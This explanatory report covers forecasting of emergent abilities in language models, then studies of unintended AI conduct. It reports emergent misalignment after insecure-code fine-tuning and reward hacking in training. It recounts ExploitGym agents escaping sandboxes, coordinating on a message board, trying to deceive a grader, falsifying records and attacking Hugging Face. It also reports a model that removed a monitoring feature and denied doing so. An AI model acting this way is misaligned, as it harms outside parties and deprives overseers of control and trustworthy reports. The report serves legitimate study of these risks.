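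Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, attributes much of the investment in AI during the 2020s to faith in scaling laws. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing tenfold every five years. After 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, it grew tenfold every 1.2 years. Investors could expect a bigger model to have a lower loss, even if nobody could tell them exactly what it would be useful for.

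*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) called this combination paradoxical. Its best-known example is GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1 percent of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-weight version got 8 percent right, and the 175-billion-weight version got 80 percent right. Gopher, a model from the AI company DeepMind, made a similar jump on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Guessing would score 25 percent on these questions. Gopher's smaller versions scored under 30 percent, and the largest scored 60 percent.

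Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's individual abilities to forecasting the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. One skill makes up a tiny share of what a model learns. Suppose one in a million of the fragments a model has to predict is a digit in a sum. If the model goes from guessing these digits to getting nearly all of them right, its penalty on them might fall from 2.3 to 0.05. The average penalty over all fragments would fall by about two millionths, too little to notice.

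### What Wei and colleagues counted as emergent

The debate about emergent abilities took its present form with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defined them as abilities "not present in smaller models" but present in larger ones. On a chart of scores against model size, such an ability appears as a flat line at the level of guessing, then a steep rise. The paper reported dozens of examples, including unscrambling the letters of a word, answering questions in Persian and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Methods could be emergent too, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answered, which helped only in models with around 100 billion weights.

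Results on the Word in Context test show how hard it was to predict whether larger models would gain a skill that existing ones lacked. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suggested that its design or training task might be to blame, and recommended building a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3 but three times the size, and it scored well above chance without that change.

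The size at which an ability appears varies between models, and Wei and colleagues did not claim otherwise. In their table, scores on MMLU rose clearly above chance at 175 billion weights for GPT-3, 280 billion for Gopher and only 70 billion for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained on more text. Developers have since built much smaller models with many of the same skills, but the paper's definition is still influential. It combines the claim that abilities appear suddenly with the claim that nobody could have predicted them. Either can be true without the other, since water boils suddenly at a known temperature, and a skill can grow slowly for years without anyone testing for it.

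### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, its chance of getting the whole task right is p to the power 10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all ten are right |
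|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The middle column improves steadily from row to row. A score that counts only fully correct answers stays near zero at first and then rises rapidly. A short test makes the early progress even harder to see. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 90 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so it will usually seem unable to do the task at all.

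The same reasoning makes GPT-3's addition scores less puzzling. If an answer has three digits and errors are independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to getting about 22, 43 and 93 percent of the digits right. That is still a large improvement, but the middle model was already well above the 10 percent expected from guessing.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of earlier claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, relied on two scoring methods. One required the output to match the correct answer exactly.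 The other gave a model credit on a multiple-choice question only if it rated the right option highest.

The multiple-choice rule can also create a jump in a task with only one step. If a question has two options and the probability a model gives to the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the model's score goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump under the multiple-choice rule, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

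Schaeffer and colleagues even produced jumps on purpose. They trained networks to recognize handwritten characters, a task at which larger networks do steadily better. When they gave credit only for getting several images right in a row, an "emergent" ability appeared. They added that researchers who search 220 tasks, about 40 ways of scoring and about 10 families of models, which makes about 88,000 combinations, are likely to find some jumps by luck.

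Schaeffer made a stronger version of the argument to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of the problem. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answers improved even while the scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that they couldn't use this to predict how large a model had to be before its scores would rise.

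### Why success on the whole task still matters

People often care only whether the whole task succeeds. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a break-in that fails at the ninth of ten steps may achieve nothing. For tasks like these, the last column of the table shows the real-world result. When the chance of getting each step right rises from 0.8 to 0.95, a system goes from failing almost nine times in ten to succeeding more than half the time. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) says that the measure that matters in practice "may be fundamentally discontinuous".

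So a jump that comes from the scoring can still have sudden effects, but if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, people can often foresee it. An evaluator who had measured the success rate for each step of a ten-step task and raised it to the tenth power would have predicted the rise. This is probably the most useful result of the dispute, because it gives evaluators a reason to record partial success as well as final results.

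This method requires the evaluator to know the steps, which is difficult when an AI agent can choose its own route. Steps also depend on each other, so an early mistake may ruin everything after it, though an agent that checks its work may recover. In long tasks, small errors in the estimated success rate per step matter a great deal. Over 100 steps, the predicted chance of finishing is 0.6 percent if the rate is 0.95 and 37 percent if it is 0.99.

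### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Several later experiments found sudden changes even with scoring that gives partial credit. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and compared the scores with each model's loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were small models trained on a lot of text or large ones trained on less.

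On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at about the level of guessing until the loss fell to around 2.2, then began to rise. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also looked at the Brier score and the probability each model gave to the right answer. Both showed a similar turning point, although the Brier score had already improved somewhat before it.

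This is good evidence that bad scoring does not explain every jump. But the loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to the text that Du and colleagues used, because a model's loss depends on how hard its training text is to predict. Another developer could not apply the same number to a new model. Du and colleagues also found the threshold by training models that crossed it, so their method is of little help in predicting a threshold that no model has crossed.

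Theory also gives reasons to expect some real thresholds. A network processes text in layers, and a task that needs a certain number of operations in sequence may need at least that many layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, however researchers score its answers. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that all jumps in ability are artifacts of scoring, but the problem is artificial, and large models have many layers.

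Sudden changes also happen within a single training run. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues. In every model with more than one layer, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones improved abruptly after training on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). At the same point, these models developed a mechanism called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in small models, using continuous internal measures instead of test scores. These findings suggest that developers might get some warning of new abilities by monitoring a model's internal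 mechanisms during training, if they know which mechanism leads to which skill.

### Luck in training

Most charts of emergent abilities show one model at each size, because training a large model many times costs too much. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds, numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

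At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others had not, and few were in between. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. Suppose the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. A developer who trains one model at each size may well see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the skill requires a model of at least the third size. With other random seeds, the developer might see no jump, or a jump at a different size.

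The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so neither side of the debate was entirely right. Each model either learns the method or fails to, but the size at which one chart shows a jump depends partly on luck. Successes first appeared at sizes well below the one where most models succeeded. There was also a true minimum, since models with one layer never managed longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them.

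Training a real language model hundreds of times was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took a small one with half a billion weights, reset its last layers to random values and retrained it 80 times on news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the text, most of the models scored near zero. At 10 percent they split into two groups, and above 20 percent all did about as well as guessing or better. This result is less impressive than the one for addition, because much of the difference lay in whether a model had learned to give a valid answer such as "B", not necessarily in how much history or law it had learned.

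Still, the finding means that a developer who trains a frontier model only once cannot know for certain which group it will fall into. The best forecast anyone could offer is a probability that the model will have a particular skill.

### Predicting a skill before any model has it

A skill is fairly easy to forecast once it has begun to improve. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Forecasting is harder when every existing model still scores at chance on the skill. Snell and colleagues approached this problem through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuning makes a skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and in even weaker models when more examples are used.

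Their method works backwards from this. They describe the score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's loss, B is roughly the score from guessing and A is how fast the score climbs once it starts to rise. E is the loss at which the rise begins. They fine-tune weak models on different numbers of examples, D, and fit a curve for how E changes:

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C.

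The researchers estimate the constants k, a and C from the data. Finally, they follow the curve down to the handful of examples a user might put in a prompt, to estimate when the skill will appear without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks, using versions of a model with 3 billion weights to predict when the skills would appear in models with 7 and 13 billion. All four predictions were close to correct. Then they removed the strongest of the small models to see how far ahead the method worked. They could still predict when the skill would appear on MMLU's exam questions from models trained with 4.3 times less computing power, and on mathematical word problems with 3.9 times less. For two language tests, the method worked only when the difference was about twofold or less.

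At Kearns's growth rate of tenfold every 1.2 years, a factor of 4.3 gives about nine months of warning, a factor of 1.9 gives four months, and a factor of a thousand gives more than three and a half years. Nine months would help a developer plan safety tests, but it is short for a government writing a law. Developers also now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning and tools, not only from pre-training. Snell and colleagues warn that their predictions might not carry over to models trained in other ways.

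Another approach is to explain scores on many tests by a few general abilities. Kearns criticizes researchers for treating a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself. A model may score well because it saw the questions in training, or fail an arithmetic problem because someone changed the names in it. He built a statistical model in which a network's size affects its abilities, and those abilities produce its scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, the statistical model predicted scores on tests left out of the data better than an existing method did. It is a promising way to predict how a network will do on a new test of a familiar kind.

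All these methods start from a task somebody has already thought of. In an example from Ganguli and colleagues, the makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, fine-tuned GPT-3 to tell adventure stories, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked. The makers could not have foreseen this by predicting when a known skill would appear.

### Whether any of this is emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to how both sides use the word "emergence". They argue that emergence in physics requires a new, simpler description of the whole system that still predicts what the system will do, and that the change need not be sudden. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and volume without tracking each molecule. By this standard, a jump in test scores is evidence of emergence only if researchers also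 show that the network has formed new, simpler internal representations that explain the jump. McKenzie also doesn't treat sudden change as part of the definition.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they describe as doing "more with less". A pocket calculator is very capable at arithmetic, but it can't use one calculation to invent a method for another problem. A mathematician solves many problems with a few ideas, often by noticing that two problems are alike. In their view, language models had at best shown emergent capability, and emergent intelligence remained unproven.

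The distinction matters less for public safety than for science, because a large collection of narrow skills could still include one that nobody expected. But the definition suggests that better forecasting would require a simple description of what happens inside a network. Researchers could use such a description to predict new skills, as engineers use the laws of fluids to predict flow.

### Forecasts and results since 2024

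Recent results show the same contrast between averages and particular skills. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In a September 2026 data insight, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. A straight line through the earlier scores would have come close to predicting GPT-6 Astra's score.

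The first AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve, gave little hint of those that followed. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September on the foundation's standard setup. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A forecast based on the model alone can therefore be far off, because what a system can do depends partly on the software around it.

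Trends for one field can also break. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that two models from that spring had exceeded the trends it had measured in cyber tasks. Even on Epoch's overall index, the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. So a straight line works well until the slope changes, and nobody has shown that they can predict such changes.

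Expert forecasts have not filled these gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and from people with strong forecasting records, found in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar mistake about cybersecurity. Experts fell behind even though Epoch's index rose steadily, because the index does not show what another 15 points will let a model do, which is usually what people want to know.

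### What would settle the question

On this evidence, developers can forecast a planned model's loss well, and its average score on familiar tests fairly well, as long as the trend continues. They can sometimes predict, a few months ahead, when a skill they have named will appear. They cannot yet predict which new skills a model will have, or when a skill will appear if no model shows any sign of it yet. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested, but the question matters less than it once did, because a gradual improvement that nobody measured can surprise people as much as a sudden one.

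A good test would be for a developer to publish forecasts before it trains a frontier model. It would give the probability that the new model will manage each of several hundred tasks, some of them dangerous, on which current models score at chance. Outsiders would choose some of the tasks so that the developer could not pick only easy cases. They would then test the finished model and search for useful or harmful skills that nobody had listed.

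The first step toward unintended effects would look much less likely if about 30 of every 100 skills given a 30 percent chance appeared, and the search found little of importance missing from the list. The new skills would really have been a surprise if the forecasts failed even when each task was scored with partial credit, or if the search kept finding serious skills that nobody had thought to list. Developers would have to repeat the test over several generations of models, because luck in training a single model could affect many of its skills at once.

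## Does training produce conduct nobody intended?

Even a perfect forecast of a model's skills would not predict how the model will use them. Arthur Samuel attributed a machine's apparent intentions to its programmer's rules. But a frontier model gets most of its rules from training, so researchers need experiments to find out whether training adds anything its designers did not ask for.

### From insecure code to bad advice

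The simplest experiment is to train a model on one narrow task and see whether its behaviour changes elsewhere. Betley, Warncke and colleagues did this in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the original model rarely wrote such code, but the fine-tuned version did so more than 80 percent of the time.

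The researchers also asked questions that had nothing to do with code. The original model gave no misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned version did about 20 percent of the time. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humanity. It sometimes answered other questions with harmful or violent advice.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They trained the model to write insecure code, and it also began expressing opinions about humanity that nobody had intended. The effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, so it isn't specific to one developer's methods.

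The researchers suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task strengthens bad behaviour in general, but how it spreads to other tasks "remains unclear", according to Nature Asia's English summary. Anthropic's blackmail experiments offer a hint, because a model's conduct there seemed to depend on which character it was playing. A model learns from pre-training text which habits tend to go together in people, so training may turn it into a generally harmful character more easily than into one that behaves badly only when writing code. This is a guess, but it would explain why the bad behaviour spread to so many other tasks.

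The 20 percent figure applies to a particular set of questions, so it doesn't mean that one in five ordinary conversations would go wrong. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* that the misalignment was surprisingly broad, but only "in some cases". The model also had no tools, so it could give bad answers but not act on them. No developer wants a product that writes insecure code, so the result matters for real products only if ordinary training accidentally rewards bad behaviour.

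### When cheating earns the reward

Ordinary training sometimes rewards bad behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as its designers intended. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records of past training and described several cases of it in a technical report. In one, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, only by sending inputs to it and comparing the outputs. Instead, it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward.

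Reinforcement learning makes whatever behaviour earned the reward more likely. Suppose an agent cheats in one attempt in a thousand, and cheating always earns the reward while honest attempts earn it a tenth of the time. If each round of training scales the frequency of each approach in proportion to its success rate, cheating rises from 0.1 percent of attempts to about 1, 9, 50 and 91 percent over four rounds. Real training moves in smaller steps, and developers close most of the loopholes they notice. But on an impossible task, honest work never earns the reward, so training can only reinforce cheating.

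OpenAI's training runs are so large that some tasks are unintentionally impossible. One agent had to create a post on a test copy of a social media site and give it a particular update time, although the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. Cheating is hard to define in such cases because the agent did what its instructions said, and companies want agents that find clever shortcuts.

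OpenAI checked how often such behaviour occurred by reviewing the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In the training runs that contributed to the main model in the breach, cheating became more common over time. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed the computers around them for ways past an obstacle. Agents sent one another unauthorized messages at a fairly constant rate, but the proportion of serious cases, such as passing on data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an approved tool, and it thinks they extended this habit to unapproved channels.

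These findings come only from OpenAI, and cheating might have increased partly because the agents became better programmers and found more loopholes. The behavior also spread less widely than in emergent misalignment. An agent that learned to cheat on one task cheated on others, which is less surprising than a coding model recommending slavery.

Training meant to make a model safer may also have side effects. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times quotes OpenAI as saying that the behavior may have come from training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an agent in the text it reads.

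### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their ability to attack computer systems. OpenAI used a collection of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards in its products to measure the models' maximum capability. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access.

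Many of the tasks probably had no solution, and no model has ever solved 198 of them. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organization that tests AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days.

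Trouble had started two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | An agent whose task needed files it could not reach tried to break out of its test environment. Others began leaving notes for one another on a shared server. | |
| 26 May | Agents got unauthorized access to the internet. | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed notes and cases of forbidden internet access. |
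| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network. | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the shared server. | OpenAI replaced the server, fixed some flaws and restarted the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents set up new message boards and reached the internet again. | |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. |
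| 16–21 July | Agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. | Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI got an alert on 19 July, linked it to the breach on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI learned of its agents' role seven days after the attack ended. The alert that led to this discovery came from agents' activity inside OpenAI, not at Hugging Face.

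An agent with an impossible task started the main message board. It found that agents working on other tasks downloaded software from the same server, and it left a request for ideas there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board.

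The agents on the board soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they had read a published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would examine the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive this grader, but METR found that OpenAI ran no such check.

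The agents organized this work among themselves. One, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Some agents tried to substitute easier programs for the ones they were supposed to attack. Others worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. Agents with little working time left ran risky experiments for the others, which often set back their own tasks.

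The attack on Hugging Face began as another attempt to learn about the grader. Agents found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online, and some thought that records stored there might reveal how the grader worked. On 11 July, one agent showed that it could get private data out of the company's systems, and hundreds of others then stopped their other work to join the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent took part. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read some internal data.

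Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Neither their plans nor any known intervention explains this, but METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs. The attack might have gone further if they had continued.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR thinks most of them wanted to find out how the scoring worked. METR used AI to sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. A way to fool the scorer would have helped with every task, not just those for which an agent could steal a solution.

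The agents often recognized that they were breaking the rules. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One recognized the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset for access, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulative.

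None of the agents in METR's records tried to alert a human, and METR's search found only three to six that considered it. In at least 96 of about 1,300 records, agents disguised actions, though these were small tests and not the large deception they had planned. Their reasoning was nearly always about fooling the automated grader and security filters, and very rarely about hiding from people.

Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR's researchers could not read them all and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often accepted an agent's own view of what it was doing. METR says it cannot rule out that the model was also deliberately deceptive. The dates and message counts are therefore more reliable than the classification of motives. The investigation did not cover how training had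 produced the behaviour, and OpenAI's account is still the main evidence on that.

### Other agents that left their tasks

Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran tests that reached real systems. It disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which it had mistakenly connected its models to the internet during security tests. According to Hindustan Times, one model was supposed to attack a fictional company but reached a real business with a similar name, where it downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. A third read a user's personal information after trying and failing to stop what it was doing. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before it stopped.

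The incident with the similar name could have been an honest mistake, because the model had been told to attack something. The model that backed off seems to have recognized a limit, but only after crossing it. These incidents are therefore weaker evidence of unwanted aims than the Hugging Face breach, in which agents often knew they were outside their task and carried on.

The UK AI Security Institute found that models sometimes used social engineering, which means deceiving or manipulating people to get information or access. Of the 19 actions it recorded, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts show that Mythos 5 was more prone to social engineering only if the institute tested both models about equally often.

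The agents on Tencent's cloud that probed a map service's defences were apparently working on a question about Chengdu Zoo. Tencent confirmed that the activity came from tests of other companies' models. Mint reports that the researchers who discovered the agents found no sign that they had entered private systems or coordinated with each other in real time. When a New York Times reporter questioned the agents, they answered that they were trying to give users accurate answers. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but this one fits what the agents did. The case suggests that an agent can start probing a website's defences without being told to attack anything.

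### Over 1,600 reports

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory that collects reports of AI systems acting against people's wishes outside the laboratory. By mid-November 2026, it had recorded more than 1,600 incidents that year. These include AI systems ignoring instructions, getting past safeguards, making up a user's consent or acting against a user's intentions, according to Mint. This category is much broader than the UN panel's definition of loss of control, because an agent that ignores an instruction may still be easy to stop.

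The reports averaged about five a day, but they came in waves. The Centre counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days up to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. Agents may really have misbehaved more that summer, but the Hugging Face breach was also in the news for much of this period, and people who have just read about rogue agents are more likely to notice and report strange behaviour.

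Calculating a rate would also require knowing how much work agents did. Suppose agents cause 10 reported incidents in a million tasks one month, and 20 in four million tasks a few months later. Reports have doubled, but the rate per task has halved. The count also misses incidents that nobody noticed, and it can include false or exaggerated reports. It does show that such behaviour also occurs outside company tests.

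### Aims of their own, or a badly secured test?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives two readings of the Hugging Face breach. Its "default interpretation" is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. Its "more insidious and grave concern" is that current training can give agents goals of their own, which they pursue even if it means knowingly breaking safety rules and hiding what they did.

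Much of the evidence fits the first reading. The agents that caused trouble mostly had tasks they could not do. Unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of ExploitGym but made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also given some agents far more time to work than its products allow, and agents with more time were more likely to join the board. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

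The agents' conduct also depended on their instructions. After the breach, OpenAI gave its agents the standard instructions and software from its coding product, which tell them to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, this could cut their tendency to attack systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. An agent with a strong goal of its own probably wouldn't change so easily. But even a hundredfold cut leaves some danger when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If 1,000 out of 20,000 agents would otherwise have attacked, about 10 still would, and a single agent was enough to start the message board.

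The second reading explains other facts better. Bad security made the breach possible, but it doesn't explain why agents that recognized the attack as wrong took part anyway, or why cheating and probing increased during training. A case outside the breach also supports the second reading, because a more secure network would not have prevented a model from giving a false answer. GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring feature from a piece of software despite instructions not to, then denied doing so, although its own reasoning acknowledged that the feature was gone (Mint).

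The agents' willingness to help one another at their own expense is harder to interpret. Some gave up their chance of passing so that others could learn something, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. But many of them believed the grader would reject them anyway for having seen a calculated flag, so they thought they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate, and the agents may simply have applied this training where nobody wanted it.

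The two readings are compatible, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI blamed alignment as much as security. But the phrase "goals of their own" covers two claims. The weaker claim is that training gave the agents an unintended habit of seeking success by any available means. OpenAI's training records and the agents' conduct in July support this well. The stronger claim is that the agents had goals they would carry from one task to the next. The evidence for this is weak, because nearly everything they did was to pass a test.

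But the message board made the difference less important than it would be for a single agent. When the agent that had started the board was running out of time, it sent its notes to PHASEONE[big], which had the same task and much more time left. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain control of a server. A project can therefore outlast every agent that works on it, even if none of them has a lasting goal.

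### An experiment that could tell them apart

According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether specific training runs reinforced the misconduct, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether a company's planned fixes would remove the cause. The most direct way to answer the first question would be to repeat part of the training. OpenAI could take a version of the model from before its reinforcement learning and train one copy on the original tasks, including the broken ones and those with loopholes, and another on the same tasks after staff had repaired or removed the faulty ones.

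Researchers would then test both copies on a sealed network with a mock outside company, so a breach would harm nobody. The security would have the same kinds of weaknesses as in July.

| Training | Test | If training caused the conduct | If the test conditions caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | Impossible tasks | Frequent attacks | Frequent attacks |
| Repaired tasks | Impossible tasks | Few attacks | Frequent attacks |
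| Original tasks | Solvable tasks | Some attacks | Few attacks |

The July breach corresponds only to the first row, where both explanations predict the same result, so more detail about the breach is unlikely to settle the dispute. The second row would be the most informative, as long as the two copies were about equally skilled. Otherwise the copy with repaired training might attack less often just because it was worse at attacking. The researchers would also need to train each copy several times, since chance can change what a model learns.

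Researchers could also test for lasting goals by leaving an agent running, with access to the mock company's systems, after it had passed its task and received its score. An agent whose only goal was to pass would have no reason to go further, so continued attempts to gain access would be much stronger evidence of a goal of its own than anything the agents did in July.

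## Do many ordinary uses of AI add up to effects nobody chose?

Collective effects can arise from software that does just what each buyer wanted, whether or not any AI agent has goals of its own. Markets are a good place to look for these effects because economists can work out what firms would charge if they competed fully and compare this with what they do charge.

### Why two firms might not undercut each other

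Two hypothetical firms sell similar products to 100 possible customers, and each unit costs the firm €1. The table shows what they earn in a day at different prices, using the demand model from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

| Price of firm A | Price of firm B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1.47 | €1.47 | €22 | €22 |
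| €1.93 | €1.93 | €34 | €34 |
| €1.66 | €1.93 | €41 | €20 |

At €1.47, the competitive price, neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge €1.93, the monopoly price. If both firms charge that much, either can earn an extra €7 the next day by undercutting the other. But if the rival responds and both prices fall to the competitive level, the firm that undercut first earns €12 a day less than it did at the monopoly price while the price war lasts.

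High prices can therefore persist without any agreement, as long as each firm expects a price cut to start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is hard to prosecute because antitrust law mostly targets explicit agreements between competitors.

### How software learns to retaliate

Calvano and colleagues tested whether pricing software would discover tacit collusion by itself. They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each row is a situation, here the pair of prices the two firms last charged, and each column is a price the program could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

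After every round, the program updates the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

In the main experiment, α was 0.15, so each new experience counted for 15 percent of the new estimate. δ was 0.95, so a euro in the next round was worth 95 cents in this one.

Suppose the program's estimate for undercutting is 640. It undercuts and earns 41, the highest profit in the table above, but the rival retaliates, and the program's highest estimate for the situation that follows is only 600. The estimate for undercutting falls to 0.85 × 640 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 600), or about 636, so the program is now slightly less likely to undercut again, despite the high profit.

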